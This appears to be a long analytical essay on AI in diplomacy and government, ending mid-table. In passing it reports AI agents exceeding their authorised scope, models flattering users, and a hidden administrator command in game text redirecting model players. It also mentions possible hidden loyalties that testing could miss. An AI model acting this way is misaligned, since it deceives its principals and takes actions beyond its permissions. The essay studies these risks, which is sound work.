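American diplomats use AI mostly for paperwork. Kruchoski's *Leading from the Edge*, a 2026 article in the Foreign Service Journal, reports that one officer used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, summarise embassies' cables and draft recommendations, and finished several days' work in an afternoon. Kruchoski, who spent 16 years at the State Department and now works for a consulting firm, also describes a six-hour contest in which ten teams of diplomats each built a working tool, including chatbots for practising negotiations. A licence for Google's office software with its AI assistant costs $36 a month, and an hour of an overseas officer's time costs more than $350, so the licence pays for itself if it saves about six minutes a month. But he says the new tools are "not for high-stakes use".

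Other governments use AI in similar ways. *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a paper by the former diplomat Slunkin (2025) published by Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that Britain's Foreign Office has a language model that drafts replies to routine emails about lost passports and marriage documents, which officials approve or edit. Ukraine has an AI-generated spokesperson that reads consular statements. Croatia's Bilateral Navigator, according to Blaser's *Beyond Borders*, combines economic, cultural and defence data on relations between any two of 193 countries. That makes 18,528 pairs, far more than a small ministry's staff could follow.

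AI agents could do more, because they can work without waiting for a question. While a diplomat sat in one UN meeting, agents could summarise a parallel session, mark the changes in a new draft resolution and prepare analysis requested by the capital. Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who has built simulated embassies, estimates in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that three diplomats with such agents could cover what used to take fifteen. The figure is his judgement, not a measurement. If he is roughly right, small delegations would gain the most, because large ones can already send someone to every meeting.

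Some diplomats think their colleagues are too enthusiastic about AI. In fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a member of the Foreign Service Journal's editorial board complains that the Journal's AI issue largely praised the technology, and warns that failures could do catastrophic damage to American diplomacy. A mistake in an email about a lost passport is easy to correct, but one in a summary of what a foreign minister said may go unnoticed until somebody has acted on it.

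### Embassies and capitals

Ambassadors have some freedom from their capitals because they know things the capital does not, and AI could reduce that advantage. Slunkin wants the State Department to build a single system that combines data from its bureaus and embassies. Pérez-Hernández points out that diplomats change posts every three or four years and usually take their knowledge with them, whereas an AI agent could tell a newcomer the country's position on an earlier draft. Officials in the capital could ask the agent the same question, and might then see less need to ask the embassy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this kind of transfer of knowledge to favour headquarters.

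Kruchoski thinks the most important innovation is happening far from headquarters. He wants Washington to provide secure platforms on which diplomats build their own tools, because their work depends on local relationships and habits that nobody at headquarters could specify. This is a good argument for letting diplomats design the software, but it doesn't settle who will make the decisions, since an embassy could build its own briefing tool and still have to wait for instructions.

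Embassies had lost influence before AI. Leaders now text each other directly, and diplomats often learn about a crisis from the news. AI will probably further reduce embassies' role in analysis and routine consular work. It should have less effect on decisions such as whether to raise a complaint with a minister this week or after her party's conference, as long as the person who knows her works at the embassy.

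Diplomacy could also become more centralised within the capital. With a capable AI adviser, a leader could prepare for a summit with two or three aides and leave out the foreign ministry's country experts, who might have warned against a foolish plan.

### The virtual Bismarck

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. This "country" is made up of millions of copies of an AI model, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A government, group or individual could use it as an adviser on geopolitical strategy. Amodei calls this adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany in 1871, partly by isolating his opponents diplomatically before fighting them. He expects it to make diplomacy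 and economic strategy substantially more effective.

He does not say how much more effective, or by what means. He lists the virtual Bismarck last, after autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda, and one of its jobs would be to improve the use of those three. Much of the danger he describes could therefore come from drones and surveillance even if the diplomatic advice were mediocre. He accepts that democracies have good reasons to want such advice, so he proposes scrutiny and guardrails rather than a ban.

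Amodei thinks a country without comparable AI would be "outsmarted at every turn". Unlike defeat in a war, a negotiated agreement requires that country's consent, so the value of AI advice depends on what it can help a negotiator persuade the country to accept.

### A bargain over fishing rights

Suppose a coastal state is selling a year's fishing rights to another country. The seller will accept $40 million or more, because it could earn $40 million from its own fleet. The buyer will pay up to $70 million, and above that it would rather fish elsewhere. Both gain from any price in between, and if they are equally patient and well informed, they might settle near the midpoint of $55 million.

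Now suppose the seller's AI works out that the buyer will pay at most $70 million. The seller can demand $69 million and refuse to go lower, and a buyer who believes this is the final offer should accept it. Knowing the limit has gained the seller almost $15 million. But the seller still can't get more than $70 million, because the buyer would walk away.

Knowing the buyer's limit is especially valuable to a seller who would otherwise have to guess it. Suppose the seller's minimum is $40 million and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 million to $80 million. The seller's best single offer is then $60 million. Half of possible buyers would reject it, so the seller gains an average of only $10 million over its minimum (0.5 × $20 million). A seller that knew each buyer's limit could ask for almost that amount and gain nearly $20 million on average. No deals would fail,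 but nearly all the benefit would go to the seller.

An adviser could do more by changing the alternatives. If it found the seller another country willing to pay $65 million, the seller would no longer accept less than that, and splitting the difference would give $67.5 million, even if the seller did not know the first buyer's exact limit. This is closer to what Bismarck did, since he was good at leaving his opponents with nobody else to turn to. A threat can also work by making the buyer's alternative worse, but it requires something like a chokepoint, which advice does not provide.

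Good advice can also help countries find deals that both want. If the seller's minimum were $75 million and the buyer's maximum $70 million, no price would satisfy both. But the seller might be able to add port access that is worth $15 million to the buyer and costs the seller $3 million. The seller would then need at least $78 million, and the buyer would pay up to $85 million. Finding such combinations across hundreds of issues is tedious for people and would suit AI well. These deals make both countries richer without giving either one dominance.

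| Situation | Seller's minimum ($m) | Buyer's maximum ($m) | Likely price ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally informed | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Only the seller knows the other's limit | 40 | 70 | Almost 70 |
| Seller finds a rival buyer | 65 | 70 | 67.5 |
| Buyer's parliament will approve at most 58 | 40 | 58 | 49 |

### Commitment and ratification

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states fail to agree mainly for two reasons: they hide or misstate what they would accept, and they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. AI advice could help a great deal in working out what the other side would accept, but much less with trust. Suppose that, as part of a deal, one state promises to build a fish-processing plant worth $20 million for another. If the second state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the first will keep its promise, the promise is worth only $8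 million to it, and better wording would hardly change that. In 2025, a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico did not stop the United States from imposing emergency tariffs on both.

AI could make a government's promises somewhat more credible by helping others check whether it is keeping them, for instance by comparing satellite pictures of a plant with the agreed schedule. But a leader who used AI to centralise decisions at home might become harder to trust. If nobody in his government can stop him from breaking a promise, foreign governments have less reason to rely on it.

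Messages that don't bind the speaker, which economists call cheap talk, can still help when both sides want the same outcome. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of simple games in which each model chose between two actions. Across 19,200 pairs, the models switched actions between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages. When each could first send the other a sentence, they switched 18.9 percent of the time and scored more points.

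Lorè and colleagues found that messages made four AI models more consistent overall, but this is weak evidence about governments. Most of the change came from two of the models, Qwen and Granite, which without messages had switched back and forth almost every round for no good reason. The messages largely stopped this switching, which is not something foreign ministries do. The study also measured how consistently the models acted, not how well they would bargain.

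Negotiators must also get agreements approved at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which a government bargains with foreigners at one table and with its own legislature, parties and interest groups at another. A deal can last only if it is acceptable at both tables. If the buyer's government would pay $70 million for the fishing rights but its parliament would reject anything above $58 million, the seller can't get more than $58 million, however well its AI understands the buyer's foreign minister.

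The parliament also strengthens the buyer's position. If it will approve no more than $58 million, splitting the difference gives a price of $49 million instead of $55 million, so a minister who can truthfully say "my parliament would never accept that" gets a better deal. A leader who had used AI to free himself from his legislature could no longer truthfully say this, so centralising power at home can reduce a state's bargaining power abroad.

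An opponent with equally good advice would cancel much of the advantage. If both sides knew each other's limits, neither could easily pass off $69 million or $41 million as a final offer, and the price would probably return to about $55 million. Amodei accepts that comparably powerful AI could counter a virtual Bismarck. He worries that no other country would have it, because the leading country could use its AI to build the next generation and stay ahead. That is possible, but a country that is behind needs less capable AI to negotiate than to fight a war. A model a year behind the best might be good enough to help a minister judge what the fishing rights are worth and when to walk away.

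A defender of Amodei's argument could reply that a state's limit is a belief, which persuasion can change. If the seller convinced the buyer that its other fishing grounds were nearly empty, the buyer might pay $80 million for rights that were worth $70 million to it. Small advantages could also add up. Gaining $3 million in one fishing agreement would not make a state dominant, but a state that gained a tenth of the available surplus in every negotiation for decades would become considerably richer at other countries' expense.

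### Language models as bargainers

The models tested so far have often failed to use what they knew about the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had AI agents bargain over several issues at once and told some of them what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information and referred to it early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. They made concessions on points the other side cared about without asking for enough on their own priorities. Opening offers influenced the result more than the agents' priorities did.

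When Cosentino and colleagues made the agents say what they wanted in return for each concession, the individual offers looked more strategic but the final agreements were no more efficient. Knowing that the buyer can pay $70 million doesn't help a seller who opens at $50 million, so the advantage in the fishing example requires a skill that these agents lacked.

Some models did not respond to differences in bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated the sale of a house. In one version, the buyer had a target price of $225,000, a maximum of $235,000, a growing family and no other house to consider. GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000 whether the buyer or the seller was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-nano often captured the whole surplus when it was the seller. A government that chose its negotiating model by general reputation could therefore make a serious mistake.

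Differences in model strength do matter when models bargain for people. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) paired stronger and weaker models as buyers and sellers of consumer goods, and the side with the weaker model did worse. The loss on a single purchase could be small, but losses would add up if many people relied on such agents. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that better AI gets better terms. The result may not apply to governments, however, because a government can have its treasury check the price before it signs.

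People may also treat an AI negotiator worse than a human one. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) studied groups of three that divided money. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled "Human". The others offered the "AI" players less and left them out of more agreements, even when the experimenters said that the AI was acting for a person. The gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group had the human label.

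A state could avoid that penalty by having a human diplomat negotiate with private guidance from the AI, which is how a virtual Bismarck would work anyway. But if the other side knew that the diplomat's every sentence came from an AI, it might react to the diplomat much as the players reacted to the label.

### The game *Diplomacy*

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players act as the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022 Meta built Cicero to play it, combining a language model with a planning program. In 40 games against people in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

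*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 analysis which found that Cicero's success came mainly from better strategy and much less from better communication. That success had at first seemed to show that AI could negotiate with people as well as people could.

Cicero needed special training to play the game Diplomacy, but Duffy and colleagues built a system that lets any language model play without it. Each model they compared played France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model. Larger models generally did better, though their scores overlapped. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders broke the rules. Results also depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to encourage attacks, one small model went from winning three games in ten to winning nine in ten.

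Negotiation reduced the advantage of OpenAI's o3, one of the best players. When the rules did not allow negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, by 3.1 points on the researchers' score. When players could talk, the gap shrank to 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 hesitated to take territory from players it had befriended, which would mean that diplomacy restrained the stronger player.

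In another test, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile countries. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command from an administrator to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted loyalties more than twice as far. The same small model played all six targets, so the test is weak evidence about which arguments would persuade a human foreign minister. The result is more worrying for ministries that let AI agents read the other side's documents, because an opponent could hide commands in them.

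### Persuading experts' audiences

The evidence that AI can persuade ordinary people is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

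| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI won even after coaching in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate their own money to charity.

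The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests AI would help diplomats less in face-to-face meetings, where their speaking speed limits how much they can say, than in written exchanges.

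A foreign minister is harder to persuade than a member of the public, since she has instructions, advisers and a reason to distrust the speaker. AI's persuasiveness therefore matters more at what Putnam called the domestic table, where a treaty needs support within each country. A government that wanted another country's parliament to ratify a treaty could use AI to talk to that country's voters. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. But the government would have to get voters to chat with a foreign state's software for 14 minutes, and the treaty's opponents could use AI too. If journalists discovered the campaign, the discovery might well lead to the treaty's defeat.

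### Forecasting other governments

Strategy also depends on predicting what others will do. Researchers usually test this skill with questions that will have a clear answer by a certain date, such as whether a leader will leave office before July. They often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In 2024, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, scored 0.179 on questions from forecasting websites, while the combined forecasts of the sites' users scored 0.149. The system was somewhat worse than a good crowd but much better than guessing, and models have improved a lot since.

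A negotiator needs to forecast what would happen if she made a particular offer. Slunkin imagines an AI that runs thousands of simulated talks and reports that mentioning a 1963 treaty, along with an offer on oil and prisoners, raises the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent. Such a number would be very hard to check. If officials found 40 comparable negotiations, 20 with the move and 20 without, and about half of the 40 had succeeded, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 31 percentage points either way. They could barely distinguish a 34-point effect from no effect, and few negotiations are that comparable. Running more simulations would not help, because they would only repeat the model's assumptions about the other side.

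Opponents would also adapt to being predicted. In an article about AI agents in diplomacy, the Belfer Center suggests that leaders might use AI to plan deceptions that confuse the other side's model, and might even accept short-term losses in a trade deal to mislead it. In the fishing example, a buyer who expected the seller to study its past purchases could refuse a few good offers each year to make its limit look like $60 million. This would be expensive, but it would make sense if the buyer had many more negotiations ahead.

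### What the tests leave out

Very little research examines AI on real foreign policy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 papers and other records on AI and related subjects and found 12 that evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of those used games as a substitute for real situations. Of the other five, which dealt with real situations, three were about wargames or military decisions, one about bias over disputed territory, and one about how models weigh national interests against ethics. None of the five appears to test whether AI gets a government a better treaty or trade deal. The screening was based on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some papers, and governments may have secret tests.

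Existing tests mostly measure one or two simple things, such as the price. In diplomacy it may matter more whether an agreement lasts and whether the two sides will still talk afterwards. A negotiator who got $69 million from the fishing fleet would score very well in an experiment, even if the angry buyer refused to renew the next year. Researchers also lack realistic data, because states are least willing to release the most useful negotiation records. Governments want several things at once, including security, money, prestige and re-election, so there may be no agreed way to score an outcome.

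Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing separate tasks, such as mapping what each party wants, spotting signs that a dispute is getting worse, or checking a draft for ambiguous obligations. They would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. This would help a ministry decide what software to buy, but it would be less useful for judging the virtual Bismarck, whose supposed advantage is combining all these tasks into a strategy.

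### Why diplomacy may resist automation

Scholars of digital diplomacy see three ways foreign ministries could use AI. Diplomats might mainly gather data for an AI system that makes the recommendations. They might keep making the decisions and use AI to follow more crises at once. Or AI might take notes and translate while diplomats concentrate on each other, perhaps in virtual reality. Ministries will probably choose differently, since some are far more willing to take risks than others. The first approach would be the most centralised, because the people running the system in the capital would do most of the interpreting.

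The same scholarship identifies two paradoxes in relying on AI. The temporal paradox is that a model learns from past crises, so it may prepare diplomats well for a similar crisis but badly for a new kind. The uncertainty paradox is that AI can make a ministry more certain while making its decisions less reliable, because the model presents biased data in a confident tone. Human experts have both problems too. Generals and diplomats have often prepared for the last crisis, and an ambassador's cable can be confidently wrong. But different ambassadors make different mistakes, so a ministry can look for errors by comparing their cables.

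Diplomats also depend on personal trust more than most officials do. During the COVID-19 pandemic they met on Zoom, but many missed seeing the other side's expressions, and video calls never fully replaced meeting in person. Pérez-Hernández thinks AI can't tell a delegation what the others left unsaid, or build trust over dinner. Slunkin agrees that negotiation will probably be the hardest part of diplomacy to automate, but he thinks AI might one day read facial expressions, and that foreign ministries could shrink to a bare minimum within 15 to 20 years. In the persuasion experiments, a chatbot changed strangers' minds in 14 minutes, which suggests that influence doesn't always take years of acquaintance. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether a minister would rely on a secret promise from someone she had never met.

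If many ministries buy the same few models, the ministries will make similar mistakes. Pérez-Hernández fears that delegations would start to frame problems the same way and lose some of the disagreement that makes talks productive. Pozniak and Sania warn of failures that hit several allied ministries at once. Two governments that check a treaty with the same model might both miss an ambiguous clause, and find out only when they disagree about what it requires.

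## Whether leaders, AI systems or suppliers would hold the control

Some of the control that officials lose to AI could end up with the AI systems, or with the companies that build them. The fourth premise is that political leaders would hold all of it. But a minister who reads only an AI system's summary of a treaty can't tell what the system left out, and a president who decided tariff exemptions from AI drafts would have the same problem.

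### The Chancellor Trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu argues that a ruler can keep the right to decide while losing the practical ability to do so. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or planning to seize power. It only takes an intermediary that chooses what the ruler reads and drafts what he signs, and whose work is much easier to accept than to check.

Niu bases the argument on imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report from a huge territory. Three episodes illustrate three ways an intermediary can gain control.

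Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao controlled reporting. He brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. He later had those who called it a deer prosecuted, which left the others too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this with training AI on human ratings. If raters prefer confident answers that agree with them, the model learns to give such answers, whether or not they are true.

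Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs gained control over the context in which the emperor made decisions. After a rebellion, the emperors began sending urgent military orders through eunuchs because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision.

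The way many AI systems choose documents could have a similar effect. These systems turn each document into a list of numbers, measure how close it is to the user's question, and pass only the closest few to the language model. If an adviser asks how a fertiliser tariff would help domestic producers, the system may find the producers' submissions but miss the farmers' complaints, which use different words, leaving the adviser unaware of them.

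Under the Ming dynasty, the emperor's secretaries controlled the default drafts of his replies. In 1380 the Hongwu emperor abolished the office of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself, but then had more documents than he could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one, which the emperor could approve or rewrite in red ink. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever they proposed.

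AI drafts could be hard to reject. Suppose a minister receives 100 drafts a day, and each takes two minutes to read but 40 minutes to check against the file. Reading them all would take over three hours, and checking them all would take almost 67. Officials also have a reason to follow the system, because they can blame the software if it is wrong but will be blamed themselves if they wrongly override it.

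### The evidence for the trap

The Chinese cases show that intermediaries have gained power in these ways, but Niu chose them to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't evidence of how often it happens. Some also fit AI better than others. Zhao Gao frightened officials into hiding the truth from the emperor, whereas a flattering model gives the ruler the answers he wants. Unlike the eunuchs, a retrieval system may have no interests of its own. Its omissions could still do harm, but they would amount to a rival policy only if whoever configured the system had one.

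In a Dutch scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Families with high scores faced strict enforcement and debt collection. Officials could in theory review the cases, but they rarely overrode the algorithm's label. This is good evidence that a system can influence how officials handle a case, but weaker evidence that ministers lost control, since a government can deliberately choose strict enforcement.

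Niu's comparison of recorded AI failures covers only ten rich democracies. A rise of 0.1 in a country's score on a UN index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year. This result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second version of the analysis gave a significant result, but it used only 48 observations from six countries. In years with recorded failures, the number of failures had no clear relation to the index.

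Even a precise result would be weak evidence about who governs. The database collects AI failures of many kinds, including those of private companies, and does not record whether any minister relied on an AI draft. Niu calls the test a plausibility probe and accepts that it can't distinguish a government that prevents failures from one that hides them.

Niu's proposed remedies are more useful than the statistics. Niu wants AI systems to log each document they found but left out, and why. An auditor could then notice, for example, that farmers' complaints never reached the minister. Niu also proposes a compulsory delay before important approvals, evaluators who do not work for the team that built the system, and a written case against every major recommendation. All of these measures slow the work, so a leader who bought AI for speed may be tempted to drop them.

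### Advisers that flatter

Human advisers flatter leaders too, but their reputations, rivals and sometimes consciences can restrain them. Niu cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that language models often agreed with users' mistaken views. A year earlier, Perez and colleagues found that models adjusted their political answers to suit the person they seemed to be talking to. Both studies are too old to show how much today's models flatter, but developers still train models partly on which answers people like.

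A flattering adviser can be nearly useless even if it is capable. Suppose 60 percent of a president's plans are good. A frank adviser approves 95 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has about an 88 percent chance of being good. A flatterer approves the same share of good plans but also 85 percent of the bad ones. Its approval raises the chance that a plan is good only from 60 to about 63 percent, though the president may feel much more confident.

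Staff could reduce the problem by asking about a plan without revealing that the president likes it, or by asking several copies of the model and telling each one that he holds a different view. If the advice changed with the view they gave, they would know to discount it. An agent that argues against the president's plans, as in DiNapoli's Presidential Model, would help only if he read its arguments. Leaders who dislike disagreement can ignore software more easily than a cabinet secretary, who might resign.

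A president whose AI adviser always agrees with him still gets his way, at least until the plan fails, so flattery doesn't necessarily move power to the AI system. He does lose control in the sense that he can't foresee what his orders will do.

### Agents that exceed their authority

AI agents can also do things that nobody told them to do. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

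In another case, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website during tests between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, which cited The New York Times. Twenty unfinished forms do little harm, but a government with a public website has to deal with other people's agents as well as its own.

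If an agent exceeded its authority in one task out of 10,000, a visa office that gave it a million tasks a year would have about 100 such cases. An unauthorised draft does little harm if an official must still sign it. An unauthorised visa refusal could make someone lose a job, and an unauthorised sanction could freeze a company's accounts before anyone noticed. Governments should therefore let agents read and draft much more freely than they let them issue decisions. But for a leader who wants to get rid of the officials who sign decisions, the main attraction of agents is that they could issue decisions without those officials.

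OpenAI tested for the problem and decided not to release the model because of what it found, which is somewhat reassuring. But a ministry that buys a model may know much less about these failures than its developer does. An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty to someone other than the leader it appears to serve, and ordinary testing could miss it.

It is also unclear who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said developers are responsible when their products hack government or private websites. It would be harder to blame the developer if a ministry had given the agent its passwords and told it to clear a backlog.

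### How governments come to depend on suppliers

Few companies can afford to develop the most capable models. Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company disclosed about $900.9 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Some of that amount is a maximum that Anthropic can reduce, but most governments could not afford even a tenth of the total.

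A government that uses a model comes to depend on it. Officials write instructions for that model, connect it to their records and learn which mistakes it makes. If they also dismiss the staff who used to do the work, they can't easily go back to having people do it.

The cost of switching limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose a rival charges $100 million a year and switching to it would cost a one-time $300 million. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to $200 million a year before the government would save money by leaving. The supplier could also use this advantage to insist on rules about how officials use the model, but it would lose the contract if it asked for too much.

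Suppliers also depend on other suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose owner, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After the first few months of 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A ministry that relied on Anthropic's Claude might therefore also depend on an agreement it has no part in.

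In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that states weaken themselves when they build companies' AI into their basic functions. He quotes an executive at the software company Palantir, who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch thinks autonomous AI will escape the law altogether, in both dictatorships and democracies. So far, however, the law still constrains suppliers, as it did Anthropic in 2026.

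### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks failed.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the president and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A civilian office using Claude to sort benefit claims would therefore have lost it over a disagreement about weapons and surveillance.

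The government relied on two statutes, and the courts treated them differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation broke the statute and violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

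On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. The statute behind it covers "any person", whereas the one in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain*. The majority therefore held that the government did not have to show bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to one agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

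The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it had retaliated, while the appeals court thought it had acted because contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic had said in public.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

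The government's best argument is that a military can't plan around a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026) made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that a critical supplier should keep control over lawful military uses. The argument is much weaker for most civilian work. If a model refuses a task in a permit office, for example, the office can usually give it to a person.

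If the ruling stands, a government that disliked a supplier's terms could threaten to designate it a supply chain risk, and this could affect many kinds of supplier outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government over unpaid bills would now be such a risk.

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has clearly won. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, which suggests that it could not immediately stop using the model. Anthropic went public in November at almost $2 trillion, so the designation did not ruin it. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller supplier facing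 the same threat would probably have given in.

### What contract limits can achieve

A contract limit can stop a government from using one company's model for a particular purpose, but the government could use another company's model unless every capable supplier refused. If there were four such suppliers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four refused. Companies might encourage each other to hold out, but each would also know that it could win the contract by agreeing.

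Suppliers also have to know what officials are doing with the model. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its special version of Claude after delivery, and a company without that access may also be unable to see forbidden uses. It would then have to rely on the model to refuse them. Like law-following AI, the model may fail to catch abuses split across many tasks that each look innocent.

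The limits in this dispute would have done little to protect people from misuse of civilian instruments. A ban on mass surveillance might prevent a visa office from scanning everyone's messages, but neither limit would stop an official from using Claude to deny a critic a tariff exemption. A broader ban on political favouritism would be harder to enforce, because the company would have to judge individual decisions without seeing the files.

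Still, Anthropic's refusal led to lawsuits in which the government had to give its reasons, an effect that an official's quiet objection rarely has. Lin called the record "slim".

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says companies like his need more separation of power than ordinary businesses. He would also let the government block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. He has an obvious interest in limiting the government, but less in letting it block models, since it could block Anthropic's.

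### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has also reached an agreement with technology companies. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and unauthorised access to computer systems, create an internal team to check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee would oversee the internal teams.

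These promises cover agents that exceed their authority, but not what a government may use a model for. A model that helped a leader punish importers could pass every audit if it stayed within the scope he had set.

On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Clayton, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its vice chairs include Michael and Scott Kupor, and Kupor's personnel office handles the new at-will posts, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Two of the people advising on AI companies are therefore also leading figures in the disputes over what suppliers may refuse and which officials have secure jobs. The group will reportedly consider whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Lori Trahan, a Democratic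 congresswoman, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

At its first meeting in October, the group asked the president's science advisers to study "model control and accountability", among other subjects, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). By early December it had met the companies. The companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report. The committee is meant to be a check on suppliers, but it could give the president another way to influence them if its members are his friends.

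The president also ordered the government to bring its public services together on one website with an AI chatbot. Whoever configures the chatbot will influence which services people hear about. iDNES.cz carried a headline about a US government chatbot that contradicted Trump's claims on subjects from elections to migration. If the headline is accurate, a leader's administration can adopt AI without making it repeat his views, at least at first.

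### A state's counter-moves

| Counter-move | What the state gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
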